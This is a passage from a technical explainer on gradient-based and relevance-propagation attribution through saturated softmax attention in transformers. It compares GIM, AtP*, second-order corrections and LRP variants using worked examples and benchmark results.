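The single-token test misses the effect of a redundant token only if the ignored tokens also have little total weight. A low weight for each one doesn't guarantee this, since a thousand tokens with a weight of 0.0005 each have a total weight of 0.5. If two redundant tokens share the other half equally, masking one of them lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.33, so the test detects its effect.

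### Flattening the weights in the backward pass

The remedy that Edin and colleagues propose changes only the backward pass, so the model's predictions stay the same. They call it temperature-adjusted softmax gradients:

1. Run the model normally and keep the scores.
2. In the backward pass, compute the weight gradients g_j as usual.
3. Divide the scores by a temperature T of 2 and apply the softmax again, which gives flatter weights α′_j. At this temperature, that is the same as taking the square root of each original weight and rescaling the results to sum to one.
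4. Use these weights in the formula for the score gradient, h′_j = α′_j(g_j − Σ_k α′_k g_k), and pass the result on to the query and keys.

In the example, the square roots are 0.704, 0.704 and 0.1, which normalize to flatter weights of 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. The average weight gradient falls from 0.99 to 0.934. Token 1's score gradient becomes 0.467 × (1 − 0.934) = 0.031, about six times the original 0.005.

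The gradient grows because token 3, which has a different weight gradient, now has enough weight to affect the average. Dividing the scores by 2 does nothing if the other tokens are masked, since their scores stay at minus infinity. It also does nothing if every token has the same weight gradient, but then no redistribution of weight could change the output.

The exact derivative at temperature T has an extra factor of 1/T, as in Litman's formula. Edin and colleagues mention this factor in a remark but don't state it in their algorithm, which specifies only that gradients are computed using the flatter weights. Including it would halve token 1's gradient to about 0.015 without changing the order of the tokens within a head. But an input word gets credit through both copying and selecting, and the factor would halve the selecting part each time the signal passed through a softmax. Anyone comparing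 two implementations should therefore check whether both include it.

### How far the correction goes

The table below extends the example to three values of the pair's combined weight. The pair's weight gradient is 1, and a third token with a weight gradient of 0 has the remaining weight.

| Combined weight of the pair | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from masking both | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
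| Sum of separate masking losses | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Sum of score gradients | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Sum of score gradients at T = 2 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

A gradient is a rate per unit of score, so its size can't be compared directly with a masking loss, but their trends can. The joint loss rises from left to right while the ordinary gradient falls by a factor of 25. At a temperature of 2, the gradient falls only by a factor of 4. The distortion is much smaller, but the most redundant pair still gets the least credit.

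The step also changes gradients where there is no redundancy. The saturated head described earlier, with weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 and weight gradients of 2, 0 and 0, has only one useful token. At a temperature of 2, that token's score gradient rises from 0.039 to 0.28. If the step improves a method's attributions, the improvement may therefore come from how it treats saturated heads in general. In the paper's first version, titled *GIM*, Edin and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't show that the gains came from correcting self-repair, because the temperature affects the backward pass in several ways.

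The flatter weights can also change the sign of a token's gradient. Token 2 of the three-token head has a score gradient of −0.10, which becomes −0.036 at a temperature of 2 and turns positive above about 2.8, although raising the token's score would still lower the original model's output.

The same temperature also affects short and long prompts differently. Suppose two redundant tokens have a weight of 0.45 each and a thousand others have 0.0001 each. After flattening, the pair holds 12% of the weight, and each token's score gradient rises only from 0.045 to 0.052. If a single token held the remaining 0.1 instead, the gradient would rise to 0.077.

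### The other two parts of GIM

Temperature adjustment is one of three changes that GIM (gradient interaction modifications) makes to the backward pass. The second is to treat the scaling factor in layer normalization as a constant. Layer normalization rescales a model's vectors to a standard size, so when a researcher removes one part of a vector, it scales up the rest and hides some of the removal's effect.

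The third change divides the gradient by 2 wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities, so that the two share the credit. GIM takes this rule from AttnLRP. The rule applies to weight times value, query times key, and a similar product in the model's feed-forward layers. According to code comments in PyHealth, a library for health-care models that includes its own version of GIM, the original implementation divides the gradients of queries and keys by 4 and those of values by 2. The factors differ because the gradient passes through two products to reach a query or key, but only one to reach a value. The rule therefore halves the credit for selecting tokens relative to the credit for copying them, which partly offsets the increase from the temperature step.

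### Does self-repair happen in real models?

Edin and colleagues searched for this redundancy in language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They used two filters, a cut-off of 0.01 and a restriction to the top 1%, to remove cases with little weight or little effect. A third filter kept only cases where the attended tokens were nearly interchangeable, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) below 0.1. They found between 65 and 1,200 instances per input.

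That is a small share of all the attention a model computes. Llama-3.2 1B has 512 heads, and prompts from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, average 336 tokens, so the model computes about 172,000 sets of attention weights per prompt. Even 1,200 instances would be less than 1% of these. But the filters are strict, and the remaining cases may include the heads that matter most for the answer.

For each instance, Edin and colleagues removed the two largest scores together, and the effect was consistently larger than the sum of the two separate effects. The temperature-adjusted gradient was closer to this joint effect than either the ordinary gradient or the sum of separate effects, and this also held for groups of three scores. Varying the third cut-off between 0.05 and 0.2 on Llama-3.2 1B didn't change the findings, though the looser settings added cases with weaker self-repair.

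They calculated these effects from the change in Σ_k α_k g_k, with the weight gradients held fixed, because running the rest of the model would have let other components compensate. The comparison therefore shows that trained heads have redundant tokens with high weights, but not how much the model's final output would change, since the calculation assumes a linear readout.

### What the benchmark results show about the temperature step

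The main test of GIM is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores methods for finding circuits, the sets of connections between components that a model uses for particular tasks. The benchmark keeps the connections that a method ranks highest, replaces the signals on the others, and measures how much of the model's performance remains at different circuit sizes.

On the benchmark's performance ratio, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best gradient baseline and 0.93 for plain edge attribution patching, which applies attribution patching to connections. The full model scores 1. A circuit can score higher by leaving out connections that work against the right answer, so a high ratio shows that a method is good at finding helpful connections. On the benchmark's other measure, how closely the circuits match the full model's performance, GIM only tied with a version of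 edge attribution patching that uses integrated gradients.

Corti, the company where Edin works, announced GIM as the leading method on the benchmark. Those results are for all three of GIM's changes together. When Edin and colleagues left out the temperature step, performance often dropped only a little, while leaving out the other two changes lowered it much more. The benchmark results are therefore weak evidence for the temperature step.

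Their tests on input tokens support the same conclusion. They replaced the highest-ranked tokens one after another with a space and measured the average relative drop in the output (comprehensiveness, where higher is better). They did the same with the lowest-ranked tokens (sufficiency, where lower is better). The table averages their results over five models and six datasets for question answering, fact-checking and text classification.

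| Backward pass | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient times input | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| With the other two changes | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| With all three, T = 2 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| With all three, T = 100 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The other two changes account for nearly all of the improvement. At a temperature of 100, the weights are almost equal across tokens, so the backward pass keeps very little information about where each head attended. Yet the scores are about the same as without the temperature step, so the test provides little evidence about which temperature is right. The original results also list identical numbers for temperatures of 1.5 and 2.5 in all 60 cells, which is probably a copying error.

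A method that corrects for self-repair should have an advantage on these tests because they remove tokens cumulatively. When two redundant tokens both rank near the top, both are removed, and the score reflects the effect of losing both. The small gain suggests either that self-repair rarely affects which input tokens rank highest or that a temperature of 2 does little to correct it.

Results also vary by model. The temperature step lowered comprehensiveness from 0.62 to 0.51 for Qwen-2.5 1.5B on FEVER but raised it from 0.50 to 0.63 for a larger Qwen model on HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. Gradients were about a hundred times larger in Qwen-2.5 1.5B than in the other models, but Edin and colleagues could not show that this caused the decline.

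### Is the joint effect the right thing to measure?

In the first version of their paper, Edin and colleagues defended the larger gradients with an analogy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him, both are responsible. By the same reasoning, two tokens that both supplied the answer should both get credit, but a token that would contribute only if another were removed should get none.

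According to the revised paper, the joint effect is relevant only if the change under study affects all the interacting scores. A component can do that by writing to the query, which every score depends on, or by writing the same feature into both tokens' keys. But changing only one key in the example causes a loss of at most 0.01, so the ordinary score gradient correctly shows a small effect.

If the redundant tokens are known, the temperature is unnecessary. Under a linear readout, the exact loss from masking a group of tokens is the sum of the group's score gradients divided by one minus the group's combined weight. In the example, this is 0.0099 / 0.01 = 0.99. But someone has to choose the group, and a 336-token prompt has more than 56,000 possible pairs for a single query. The formula also gives only a number for one head, while the temperature step produces a gradient that can be backpropagated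 into earlier layers.

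## How can a patched query or key be traced through a saturated softmax?

When a researcher compares two prompts, the second prompt supplies a specific new value for each query and key. The softmax takes little compute, so the researcher can calculate the attention weights that the new value would produce and use a gradient only for the rest of the model. Kramár and colleagues introduced this correction in AtP*, an improved version of attribution patching. It uses the actual weights before and after the patch, unlike temperature-adjusted gradients, which flatten the weights artificially.

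### Why attribution patching misses queries and keys

One of their prompt pairs asks which country a city is in, with Barcelona in the first prompt and Beijing in the second. To test one key by activation patching, a researcher runs the first prompt with that key replaced by the corresponding key from the second. Attribution patching estimates the effect by multiplying the change in the key by the gradient with respect to the key. For one query, this equals the score gradient h_j times the change in the score, and h_j is close to zero on a saturated head.

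The saturated head from earlier has weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 and weight gradients of 2, 0 and 0. Lowering its first score by 5 changes the output by −1.46, but attribution patching, which uses the score gradient, estimates a change of only −0.20, less than a seventh of the actual effect.

If the two prompts are swapped, the patch raises the score by 5 from the lower starting point. The score gradient at that point is 0.37, which predicts a change of +1.87, while the true change is +1.46. For the same two states, the gradient therefore severely underestimates the change in one direction and moderately overestimates it in the other.

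Underestimates do more harm than overestimates. Kramár and colleagues rank every component by its attribution patching estimate, then run activation patching on the top candidates. The second step exposes overestimates, but it misses important components ranked near the bottom.

### Recomputing the weights exactly

The correction for a query has three steps:

1. Run both prompts. Keep the queries from the second, and the keys and attention weights from the first.
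2. Combine the second prompt's query with the first prompt's keys and apply the softmax, which gives new weights α′_k.
3. Subtract the old weights, multiply by the weight gradients from the first prompt, and add up:

estimate for a query = Σ_k (α′_k − α_k) g_k

A key needs one more sum, because every query that can attend to its position uses it. Writing α_qk for the weight that query q gives to token k, the formula is

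estimate for key j = Σ_q Σ_k (α′_qk − α_qk) g_qk

In the example, the weights change from 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 to 0.248, 0.376 and 0.376. Only the first token has a nonzero weight gradient, so the estimate is −0.732 × 2 = −1.46, which matches the true change. Swapping the prompts gives +1.46, which is also correct. Both estimates are exact because the example assumes a linear readout. In a real model, the estimate is a linear approximation of everything that happens after the weights.

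#### What it costs

The query correction takes about as much computation as the model's ordinary attention. The key correction takes a lot of computation if done naively. With T tokens, each head has T keys to patch, and each patch can change up to T weights for each of up to T queries. That is on the order of T³ operations per head, or about a billion for a 1,024-token prompt.

Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the order of T², about a million. When only token j's score changes, the other weights keep their proportions to one another, so the new weight of token j determines the whole row. For one query, the double sum then shrinks to

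estimate = (α′_j − α_j)(g_j − ḡ) / (1 − α_j)

The value of α′_j comes from the logistic formula for raising one score, given earlier for ignored tokens. The average weight gradient ḡ has to be computed only once per query. The query and key corrections together take less compute than two forward passes of the model, since a forward pass includes the feed-forward layers as well as attention.

This formula also links the score gradient to masking. For a tiny change in the score, α′_j − α_j is α_j(1 − α_j) times that change, so the formula reduces to h_j times the change. If the patch removes the token, α′_j is zero and the formula gives −h_j / (1 − α_j), which is the masking loss with its sign reversed. Patches from another prompt usually fall between these two cases.

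In 32-bit arithmetic, when the top score leads by about 18, its weight rounds to exactly 1 and dividing by 1 − α_j becomes division by zero. The correction is meant for saturated heads, where this can happen, so Kramár and colleagues work with logarithms and compute the top token's odds directly from the scores.

#### What it leaves uncorrected

The correction changes the estimates for queries and keys only. If a neuron in an earlier layer affects a key, the neuron's estimate still comes from an ordinary backward pass, which goes through the softmax and includes the small score gradient. In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues discuss extending the correction to connections between components, where the change that an earlier component makes to a later query or key is known.

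It also leaves the estimates for redundant tokens small, which is right when a patch changes only one of their keys.

### The Pythia-12B experiment

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP* on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, they measured how much patching each query, key, value and head output at each position changed the model's loss for the answer "Spain". They then plotted each component's rank by this true effect against its rank by estimated effect.

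Recomputing the weights removed much of the error that plain attribution patching made on Pythia-12B's keys and queries, and a second correction, GradDrop, removed some more. Kramár and colleagues state that most of the improvement in this case came from recomputing the weights, but they don't quantify either correction's share.

GradDrop addresses a different problem: a component's direct effect on the output may nearly cancel its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% reduces the estimated total to 0.01. GradDrop runs one backward pass per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero, which breaks the cancellation in some passes. It then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

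It made a bigger difference for neurons in the feed-forward layers, where recomputing attention weights doesn't apply. On the same prompt pair, it greatly improved the ranks of the three worst-missed neurons. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which points to strong cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

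The extra backward passes are worthwhile only in some settings, because cancellation depends on the particular prompts and averaging over many prompt pairs already reduces it. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend both corrections for a single prompt pair. Over many pairs, they recommend only the recomputed weights for queries and keys, and plain attribution patching for neurons.

Their evidence concerns ranks, so a component could move to the right rank while its estimate is still the wrong size. They also found that AtP* did notably worse on one task, which involves choosing between names, when they patched from the clean prompt into the altered one. They have no satisfactory explanation for this. Saturation of the head's own softmax is unlikely to be the cause, since recomputing the weights handles it in both directions.

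### Does most of the error come from further downstream?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, released in June 2026, argue that the main error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and that corrections at the patched component miss it. They expand the true effect of replacing an activation a with a + δ:

effect = (gradient · δ) + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the matrix of second derivatives of z with respect to the activation, so the second term measures how much the gradient changes along the patch. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang add the second, which they get by differentiating the product of the gradient and δ. This takes an extra backward pass, which gives Hδ without building H, which would be far too large.

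The remainder grows with the cube of the change's size, so a single correction can be inaccurate for large patches. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal parts and applies the two-term estimate at the start of each part, which shrinks the bound on the remainder by a factor of K².

The error was measured on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the factual task, it predicts the next word of a factual statement.

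| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |

One head in layer 4 of GPT-2 ranked 7th of 144 heads by true effect on the name task. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. A single second-order correction moved it to 12th.

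On the factual task, the error stayed above 30% for every model, even with five steps. Integrated gradients with ten steps did no better on the three models where Zhang and Wang ran them. Averaging the gradient along the path should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, so curvature may not be the only source of the remaining error.

#### The second-order correction on a saturated head

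The worked example shows how the correction behaves when the patched quantity is a score. For comparison, Tanyel and Ayvaz take the gradient midway between the two states and prove that the error for replacing a whole state is then only third-order.

| Estimate | Score falls by 5 | Score rises by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score gradient | −0.20 | +1.87 |
| One second-order correction | −0.67 | +4.22 |
| Five steps | −1.50 | +1.50 |
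| Score gradient at the midpoint | −1.59 | +1.59 |
| Recomputed weights | −1.46 | +1.46 |
| True change | −1.46 | +1.46 |

With a single correction, the estimate is less than half the true effect in one direction and nearly three times it in the other. The overshoot resembles the result on Pythia-410M, where one correction doubled the error and five steps reduced it again. The correction does even worse under extreme saturation. If the top weight is 0.999999 and the patch lowers its score by 20, the output falls by 2.00, but the corrected estimate is about −0.0004 because the second derivative is almost as small as the first.

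The ratio of the second term to the first is still useful as a warning. Zhang and Wang call its absolute value the reliability score and suggest correcting components that score above a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3. The saturated head scores 2.4, far above that range. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, but only about a third of those had errors that large.

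Taking five steps and using the midpoint gradient both work well here, but both need gradients at states between the two prompts, and those states differ for each patched score. Recomputing the weights needs only one backward pass, on the first prompt.

Zhang and Wang suggest a shortcut that computes one second-order product for all components at once and reads off each component's share. Each share also includes the component's interactions with all the others, so it differs from the correction their formula defines. Computing that correction exactly requires a separate product for each component.

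### Do the two results conflict?

The experiments don't conflict, because they tested different components. Zhang and Wang patched head outputs, while recomputing the weights changes the estimates only for queries and keys. A head's output has already passed through that head's softmax, and the model then projects it linearly and adds it to the residual stream, so the error has to come from nonlinearities later in the network. Part of it may come from saturated softmaxes in later heads, which the output reaches through their queries and keys. Zhang and Wang don't separate that part from the effects of normalization and feed-forward layers.

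They do report a direct comparison on Pythia-410M, where their version of AtP* lowered the median error on head outputs from 4.4% to 2.9% and the second-order correction lowered it to 1.0%. But they had to write their own version of AtP*, and as described, it differs from the original. It linearizes the softmax in the backward pass, while the original recomputes the softmax exactly, and it drops gradients where a component's activation region changes, while the original drops them layer by layer. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about either of AtP*'s original corrections.

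Their broader claim that a component's own nonlinearity matters little rests mainly on evidence from neurons. They first argue that the second derivative of the neuron's activation function hardly correlates with the second derivative of z (r = 0.04), and that using the former as a correction gives errors above 750%. But that correction, ½ f″(x) δ² for a neuron with input x and activation function f, leaves out how strongly the neuron's output affects z. It therefore can't estimate a change in z, even when the neuron's own curvature causes all of the error.

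Their other measurements on neurons support the opposite conclusion. A researcher can patch a neuron's value before or after the activation function. Kramár and colleagues note that the intervention is the same either way, so the true effect is too. The estimates differ because only the gradient taken before the activation function has to approximate that function.

| Median error of the estimate | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B |
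|---|---|---|
| Patched before the activation function | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| Before, with second-order correction | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| Patched after the activation function | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| After, with second-order correction | 4.0% | 6.1% |

For neurons, computing the activation function exactly cuts the median error by more than 80%, with no extra backward pass. This beats the second-order correction applied before the function, and adding that correction afterwards changes little. Most of the error for neurons therefore came from the component's own nonlinearity, contrary to the paper's general claim. Recomputing attention weights follows the same reasoning, since it computes the nearby nonlinearity exactly and then uses the gradient with respect to its output.

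Neither paper measures how large the errors for queries and keys remain after the weights are recomputed. Kramár and colleagues compare only ranks, and Zhang and Wang didn't patch queries or keys. The two corrections could also be combined, using the exact change in the weights as δ and computing the second-order term with respect to the weights to account for curvature after the softmax. This would add nothing in the worked example, because the readout is linear. In a deep model it should help most for heads in early layers, where more of the network lies downstream.

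## Should relevance pass through the softmax at all?

The corrections so far try to carry credit through the softmax more accurately, but another option is to send none through it. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, treat the attention weights as constants in the backward pass, so all the credit flows through the values. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, argue that this loses part of the explanation and derive a rule that sends some credit to the scores. Both methods are versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and experiments comparing them give conflicting results on which is better.

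### Dividing up the output layer by layer

LRP began as a way to compute how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's prediction. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers to measure how much each head contributed. The method treats the output z as relevance to distribute, and the total should stay the same in every layer back to the input, a property LRP researchers call conservation.

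In a linear layer, each input gets relevance in proportion to what it added. If a neuron's value of 10 is the sum of 8, 4 and −2, and the neuron has a relevance of 5, the inputs get 4, 2 and −1. Gradient times input gives the same numbers for linear layers. Both methods can therefore run as gradient times input with a few operations changed, which takes one forward and one backward pass.

An attention head has two kinds of nonlinear operation: the softmax, and products of two input-dependent quantities (weight times value, and query times key). The two methods handle these differently.

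### Freezing the weights

Once the weights are constants, the linear rule applies, and within a single head it gives each value the attention-times-gradient product α_j g_j. The relevance then continues through each value into the layers that produced it, so there is no need to multiply maps from different layers. In code, one call per head freezes the weights by detaching them from the backward pass.

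Ali and colleagues justify freezing the attention weights by conservation, because ordinary gradient times input counts part of the output more than once. In the three-token head, it attributes the whole output of 1.5 to the values. It then attributes another 0.61, the sum of s_j h_j, to the keys, and the same amount to the query, because each score is a product of a query and a key. For a simplified head, they prove that the surplus is twice the covariance between the scores and the tokens' vectors, measured along the gradient. They conclude that gradient times input over- or underrepresents some heads.

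They also freeze the scaling factor in layer normalization, where gradient times input loses almost all the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues use the same rule, so the methods differ mainly in how they handle attention. They call the frozen version CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

### Sending relevance through the softmax

Under AttnLRP's halving rule, which GIM also uses, the weight α_j gets ½ α_j g_j and its value gets the other half. The softmax rule then passes the weights' relevance to the scores:

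1. Approximate each weight by a straight line at the current scores: α_k = Σ_j (∂α_k/∂s_j) s_j + b_k. The constant b_k is whatever makes the two sides equal.
2. Divide the relevance R_k of each weight in proportion to the terms in this sum. Score j gets (∂α_k/∂s_j) s_j R_k / α_k from weight k, and b_k keeps the rest.
3. Add up what score j gets from all the weights. Its own weight contributes s_j (1 − α_j) R_j, and every other weight contributes −s_j α_j R_k.

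The sum is

relevance of score j = s_j (R_j − α_j Σ_k R_k)

Substituting R_k = ½ α_k g_k gives ½ s_j α_j (g_j − ḡ), which is half the score times the score gradient. The halving rule then splits this between the query and the key. For the three-token head, the totals are:

| Relevance received by | Gradient times input | Frozen weights | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
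| Keys | 0.61 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Query | 0.61 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Total (output is 1.50) | 2.72 | 1.50 | 1.06 |

Because the rule multiplies by s_j, adding a constant to every score moves relevance between tokens, as with any score-times-gradient product. How much of this shift reaches the input depends on where the constant comes from. If it comes from a learned bias in the layer that computes the keys, the bias absorbs its share of the relevance and the tokens' credit does not change. If it comes from a component that all the token vectors share, the tokens receive that relevance. The query's total does not change in either case because the score gradients sum to zero.

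The halving rule has a similar problem, because its attributions depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* gives the example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Multiplying 2 and 3 first gives the factors relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying 3 and 4 first gives 12, 6 and 6. In a small image classifier whose attention had no softmax, reordering the multiplication left the predictions unchanged, but the two sets of attributions correlated at only 0.79. The softmax prevents this reordering in an ordinary head, so the experiment doesn't show how much the problem matters in language models.

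### Where the missing relevance goes

In the table, relevance of 0.75 enters the softmax under AttnLRP and 0.31 comes out. The rest goes to the constants b_k. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by comparing the softmax to a layer with a bias, since it gives equal weights when all the scores are zero, and no score is responsible for those weights. They accept strict conservation for normalization and for products, which output zero when their inputs are zero.

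The comparison explains only part of the loss. In the saturated head with weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, a relevance of 0.98 enters the softmax and 0.09 comes out, so the constants absorb 0.89. With equal weights, the head would add 0.67 to the output, so after halving, the default behaviour accounts for 0.33 of the absorbed relevance. The rest is approximation error, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge is part of the bias term. The total relevance can also change sign. In the sink head with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a relevance of 0.15 enters and −0.30 comes out.

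Earlier versions of LRP for transformers made the softmax conserve relevance, either by dividing the bias term equally among the scores or by passing each weight's relevance straight to its score. Both rules can give relevance to a score of zero, and the next step divides by that score. When Achtibat and colleagues tried these rules on a question about Mount Everest, the relevances reached about 10¹⁵ in size, while those from AttnLRP and freezing stayed between −4 and 4.

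### A word that steers attention without being copied

Freezing the attention weights conserves relevance by assigning none to the query and the keys. Suppose a small model reads "red 4 blue 7 blue" and should predict "7". At the last word, a head puts 0.9 of its weight on "7" and 0.1 on "4". Let z be the logit of "7" minus the logit of "4", and suppose its gradient is 2 with respect to the weight on "7" and −2 with respect to the weight on "4". Then z is 1.6. If the last word were "red", the two weights would swap and z would be −1.6.

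| Token | Frozen weights | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| "4" | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| "7" | 1.80 | 1.10 |
| Last "blue" | 0 | 0.20 |

The last word decides the answer, but freezing gives it no credit because the head copies nothing from it. Freezing can also miss the earlier "blue" if another head used it to label "7" as the number that follows "blue" and that label affects only the key. Achtibat and colleagues argue that freezing is less faithful for this reason, and that it makes queries and keys impossible to explain.

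AttnLRP gives the last word only 0.20 credit, although replacing it changes the output by 3.2. If the head put 0.999 of its weight on "7", replacing the last word would change the output by 4.0, but its credit would fall to 0.007. The rule therefore gives the least credit for steering the head when its attention is most concentrated, because the rule uses the same small score gradient that makes attribution patching underestimate saturated heads.

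### Tests on language models

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods with deletion curves. They removed tokens or image regions most relevant first, then least relevant first, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A good ranking gives a large area. They also asked two models questions about a text and checked whether the token ranked most relevant was part of the correct answer.

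| Model and task | Measure | Frozen weights | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 2-7B, film reviews (IMDB) | Area | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMa 2-7B, next word in Wikipedia | Area | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| ViT-B-16, image classification | Area | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| Flan-T5-XL, question answering | Top token correct | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, question answering | Top token correct | 0.50 | 0.96 |

AttnLRP won every comparison, but the largest gap, on Mixtral, is weak evidence about attention. Mixtral also uses a softmax to choose between groups of feed-forward layers, which themselves multiply computed quantities together. Achtibat and colleagues themselves attribute AttnLRP's advantage on Mixtral to these extra nonlinearities. On Flan-T5-XL, which has only standard attention layers, the gap was three percentage points. On the image model, freezing scored only 2.53 in its original form, and most of the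 improvement came from a noise-reducing rule for linear layers that Achtibat and colleagues added to both methods.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* tested attributions on subject-verb agreement, where the verb's subject should rank high. It took cases from 29,000 natural sentences where a model correctly chose the singular or plural form of a verb, then attributed the difference between the two forms' logits to the input tokens. The table shows how often the subject was among the top two tokens.

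| Model | Random | Frozen weights | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| BERT large | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

AttnLRP did better on BERT and Llama and worse on GPT-2. A third method, ALTI-Logit, which also freezes the weights, did best on GPT-2, scoring 0.87 and 0.89. The architectures are similar, and the paper does not explain why the results differ.

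One possible cause is the start-of-text marker. On Llama, ALTI-Logit gave high relevance to both this marker and the subject, and freezing also focused strongly on the marker in the Mount Everest example. If the marker takes one of the top two places, only one is left for the subject. Under freezing, a sink's high weight can give it substantial credit even if its value is small. Nobody has tested this explanation, and GPT-2 may also treat the first word of a text as a sink.

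### Leave-one-out tests on BERT

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* tested attributions on BERT models trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using short sentences from SST and longer texts from IMDB. For each text, it masked each token in turn, recorded the change in the predicted class's logit, and correlated these changes with the attributions. It also measured the gap between deletion curves.

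| Dataset and ranking | Correlation with leave-one-out | Gap between deletion curves |
|---|---|---|
| SST, frozen weights | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| SST, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| SST, leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| IMDB, frozen weights | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| IMDB, AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| IMDB, leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, freezing agreed much better with leave-one-out. The study tested which layers were responsible by replacing AttnLRP's attention rules with freezing in one layer at a time, then in the first or last several layers together. The largest gains came from the middle and late layers, with peaks around layers 6 and 10 of 12. In earlier layers, AttnLRP's rules sometimes helped.

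Several of the middle and late layers spread their attention more evenly. AttnLRP's errors there are more likely to come from multiplying by the score than from the softmax derivative. The study suggests the derivative is the cause because it poorly reflects the effect of removing a token when the scores are large but similar, but on the diffuse head described earlier, the score gradient was within about 10% of the masking loss. If all ten scores in that head are 10, AttnLRP gives the unusual token's score a relevance of 0.45, and if they are all −10, it gives −0.45. The weights and the masking loss of 0.10 are the same in both cases.

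The study scaled every map to sum to one, which may also have hurt AttnLRP's results. If the maps kept their signs, dividing a map by a negative total would reverse the sign of every value and of the map's correlation. AttnLRP doesn't conserve the total, so the total could be negative even when the predicted class has a positive logit.

### Conservation and localisation in image models

In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) extended LRP to vision transformers that reduce an image's resolution in stages, and compared the two attention rules. Freezing kept 0.82 of the relevance and the expansion used in AttnLRP kept 0.29, so they made freezing the default. The expansion localised objects better on ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, which they attribute to double-counting a shortcut through the attention of the class token, the position that the classifier reads.

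The conservation result confirms that freezing does what its designers intended, but it doesn't show that the map is right. A method that divided the output equally among all patches would also conserve relevance perfectly, without showing which patches mattered.

The localisation result is also limited. The pointing game checks whether the highest value on the map falls inside the object. On 100 images, AttnLRP scored higher than HiLRP on ViT-B (0.78 against 0.70) but lower on DeiT-B (0.84 against 0.90), a model with a similar architecture. Differences this small could be due to chance.

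Nishankar and colleagues also found that the pointing game can't detect broken maps. When they applied AttnLRP without new rules to five staged models, the relevance summed to zero on four of them and to about three times the logit on the fifth, yet the pointing scores were between 0.80 and 0.98. They attribute the failures to normalization layers that had no rule, so the failures are not evidence against the expansion. The objects in their test images are large and centred, and on two other localisation measures, a blurred spot in the middle of the image scored higher than every method.

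### Do the metrics explain the conflict?

The same attribution can score well on one metric and badly on another. In the example with the coloured numbers, removing the last "blue" would change the answer, so a method that credits it scores well on a leave-one-out test. A localisation test that marks "7" as the correct evidence counts the same credit as a mistake. Deletion curves, like GIM's tests, can favour methods that credit redundant words, while leave-one-out may show no effect from removing any one of them.

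The choice of evaluation metric explains some of the disagreement. On SST, with the same model and texts, freezing won on leave-one-out and AttnLRP won narrowly on deletion curves. On IMDB, the leave-one-out ranking did less than half as well on deletion curves as either method. Long reviews often repeat their verdict, so removing one word can have little effect even when the words that express the verdict matter as a group.

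But the results don't follow the pattern we would expect from the metrics. Freezing did better on leave-one-out in BERT, although that metric should favour the method that credits steering. AttnLRP found the verb's subject more often in four of six language models, although localisation should favour the method that credits only copied content. With deletion curves on IMDB reviews, the better method depended on the model, with AttnLRP ahead on LLaMa 2 and freezing ahead on BERT.

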